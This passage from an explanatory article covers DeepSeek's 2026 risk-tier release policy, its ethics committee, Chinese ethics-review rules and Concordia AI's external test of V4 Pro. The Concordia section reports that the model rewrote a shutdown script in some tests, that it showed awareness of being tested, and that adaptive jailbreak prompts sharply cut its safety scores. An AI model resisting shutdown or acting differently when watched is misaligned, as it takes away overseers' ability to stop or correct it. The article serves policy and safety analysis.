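- **Loss of control**, where people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists almost the same four risks, so DeepSeek was probably writing for regulators in Brussels as well as Beijing.

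According to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！* (2026), evaluators ask in each area what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the protections available in a given release channel reduce the risk enough. The second question matters because a model may be able to deceive people without being inclined to.

DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest open-weight model and with the leading models that other companies offer only through controlled services. The result puts the model in one of three tiers:

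| Tier | How the model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek needs before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | A pass in the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above that model, but below the leading controlled models | A red-line analysis, strict protections, a test without guardrails, and approval from the company's ethics committee |
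| L3 | Level with or above the leading controlled models | A red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin, and the committee's approval |

In a red-line analysis, staff estimate the risk that would remain after all the protections and how far that is from a level the company considers unacceptable. DeepSeek relies on expert judgement for this and sets no fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). The company also doesn't commit to publishing the full analysis. Each risk area gets its own tier, so a model with unremarkable scores overall could still be rated L3 for cyberattacks.

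Approval for the hosted service does not cover the weights. The service's guardrails stay on DeepSeek's servers, so evaluators have to test the model without them before an open release. 程 lists this test as a condition for L2, while 刘 reports that it is required for every model DeepSeek plans to publish.

For L2 models, DeepSeek prioritises protections that still work after release, and it must consider releasing the model in stages. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, it can pause the release, switch to another version or remove the dangerous ability, according to ifeng's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). DeepSeek also promises that its licence and acceptable-use terms will cover the four kinds of harm. That promise is hard to reconcile with the permissive MIT License, which ChinaTechNews expects DeepSeek to keep.

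### A standard that moves with the competition

The tiers depend on what other labs have released, so an unchanged model can move to a different tier. Suppose that Heron, the invented lab, adopts DeepSeek's policy and uses a hacking test marked out of 100. The strongest open-weight model scores 62 and the leading controlled model scores 85. On Monday, Heron 4 scores 70, so it is L2 and the committee has to approve its release. On Wednesday, a rival publishes the weights of a model that scores 74, so Heron 4 becomes L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval.

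There is a reasonable case for this design, because holding back a model weaker than one anybody can download protects very few people. But the rival may have tested its model badly or not at all, and its decision to release that model still makes Heron easier to approve. DeepSeek seems to be aware of this weakness in the marginal risk standard, since its evaluators must also record a release's cumulative contribution to risk. Published accounts of the policy do not explain what happens if the cumulative figure is high.

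The comparison with controlled models also means L3 will rarely apply to a lab that trails the American leaders, as DeepSeek does, unless the lab catches up in a single area such as hacking.

### Who has a say

The ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs. Its members come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can also invite outside experts when it thinks they are needed. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* describes the committee as newly established. None of the published accounts names an approver for L1 models.

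DeepSeek has separate teams for evaluating safety and managing releases, which should make it harder for a launch date to influence test results. The separation is weaker on the committee, where product and operations staff help judge the results and have good reason to want the model out on time. Liang Wenfeng also controls nearly all of the company's votes, so a committee of employees would probably struggle to resist him.

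Published accounts of the policy describe no step at which DeepSeek informs a ministry or gives an official a vote. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with each release, summarising the test results, including any from external evaluations, and giving its reasons for releasing the model. An official who relies on the card will get it at the same time as everyone else. The accounts mention no requirement to have an external evaluation or to wait for one to finish.

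The state has some indirect influence on the standards. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, and the government-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory. Officials could shape a later version of that framework without seeing a DeepSeek model. They would learn more if DeepSeek staged its release, opening the hosted service some days before publishing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.

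The policy should also make it easier to question the company. An official who knows a model is coming can now ask which tier it is in for each risk and request the results of the test run without guardrails. Before December, the official might have had to ask whether the model was safe, which is much easier to answer vaguely.

The reliability of the answers would depend on how seriously DeepSeek follows its own rules. 刘 doubts that companies will always keep voluntary safety commitments that conflict with their commercial interests. DeepSeek's commercial interests are mixed. It wants developers to adopt its models quickly, but it is also preparing a stock market listing, and a serious incident involving one of its models would be very damaging.

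### What the state's ethics rules add

DeepSeek's committee resembles one that Chinese rules already require. In 2023 the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other bodies issued trial measures on ethics review in science and technology, which took effect that December. They cover AI alongside fields such as medicine, and for a company the procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. A company whose AI research touches on ethically sensitive areas sets up a review committee of at least seven people, including someone from outside the company. Within 30 days it registers the committee's members, charter and working rules on a national platform.
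2. The committee reviews a research project before the work begins.
3. If the project is on a special state list, the company then asks the local government or the authority for its industry to organise a second review by at least five outside experts. These experts can't be members of the company's own committee.
4. Within 30 days of approving a listed project, the company registers the research plan and the outcome of both reviews. It also submits a report on its ethics work each year.

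The list includes the development of models and applications that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes. It also includes highly autonomous decision systems for settings that pose safety or health risks. A general chatbot model could easily fall under the first entry, but that entry, much like the CAC's filing, concerns influence on the public. Neither entry mentions cyberattacks or weapons.

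The second review is the part of the procedure closest to pre-release review, because the committee has to take into account the opinion of outside experts whom an authority has chosen. But it applies to research, and a company can finish it long before there is a model to test. If Heron's engineers plan Heron 4 in March, the experts might review the research plan in April. The model would not exist until September, and it might be much better at hacking than anyone expected. The company has to seek a new review if the ethical risks change significantly, but its own staff would have to notice the change first.

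A listed project can skip the second review, by outside experts, if the state already regulates it through approvals or similar measures that take ethics into account. A lab might argue that the CAC's filing is such a measure, although the filing covers a public service and not the research behind it.

DeepSeek's minimum of seven committee members matches the national rule, probably not by coincidence. But the published accounts list only internal teams and describe outsiders as occasional guests. The committee may have an outside member whom those accounts omit, or DeepSeek may have registered a separate committee with the state. There is no public record of the authorities organising an expert review of a DeepSeek model.

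In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft rules specifically for AI. They kept the internal committee and the outside experts, and added service centres that could carry out reviews for companies. These centres would help small labs that lack suitable staff, but DeepSeek has the staff. For an open release, it still matters more whether anyone reviews the finished model.

### Concordia AI's test of V4 Pro

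DeepSeek did commission an outside test, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). It covers the same risks as the December policy, with chemical and biological harm as separate areas. DeepSeek paid for the work, but the two agreed the fee in advance, Concordia designed the tests and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek had no right to revise or veto the findings.

Concordia sent questions and tasks to the model through a programming interface, both with and without extra guardrails. It used standard benchmarks and had testers try to get around the safeguards. For comparison, it tested the April version of V4 Pro, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

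The August version was less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws, but it could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it beat human baselines on some benchmarks, and Concordia thought it might help people solve problems in laboratory work with both peaceful and harmful uses.

The best-known result concerns shutdown. In a typical test, a model works on a task in a simulated computer system where a script is about to switch it off, and the testers check whether it changes the script. V4 Pro rewrote the script in 40 percent of the relevant cases without guardrails and in 12 percent with them. Guardrails can therefore prevent many of the rewrites, but only in the hosted service.

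These rates are uncertain because Concordia AI found in the test records that the model often showed awareness of being tested, including on shutdown benchmarks. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or it may treat the script as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve, so the true tendency could be lower or higher than 40 percent. Concordia also found that the model had only a limited ability to copy itself or act covertly for long periods, so it would probably have struggled to do much with the extra time.

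The tests of deliberate misuse are more worrying for an open release. When attackers adapted their prompts to the model's answers, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails recovered between 18.2 and 47.3 points. Concordia describes its testing as black-box, meaning it used only the model's inputs and outputs, so the results do not cover retrained versions of the model.

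Concordia published its assessment on 25 November, too late to affect the release of V4 Pro 0813, DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) gives the release date as 13 August. It does not give a separate date for the upload of the weights, but even a delay of several weeks would have put them online well before the assessment. DeepSeek could have seen early results in private, though there is no public evidence that it did. By November, it could use the findings only to improve the guardrails on its own service and to train the next model.

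An earlier test might not have stopped the release either. Based on Concordia's results, the model would probably have been L1 in every area under the December policy, so DeepSeek could have published the weights without asking its ethics committee. It would still have had to consider the shutdown result in its ordinary safety assessment, because evaluators look at a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.
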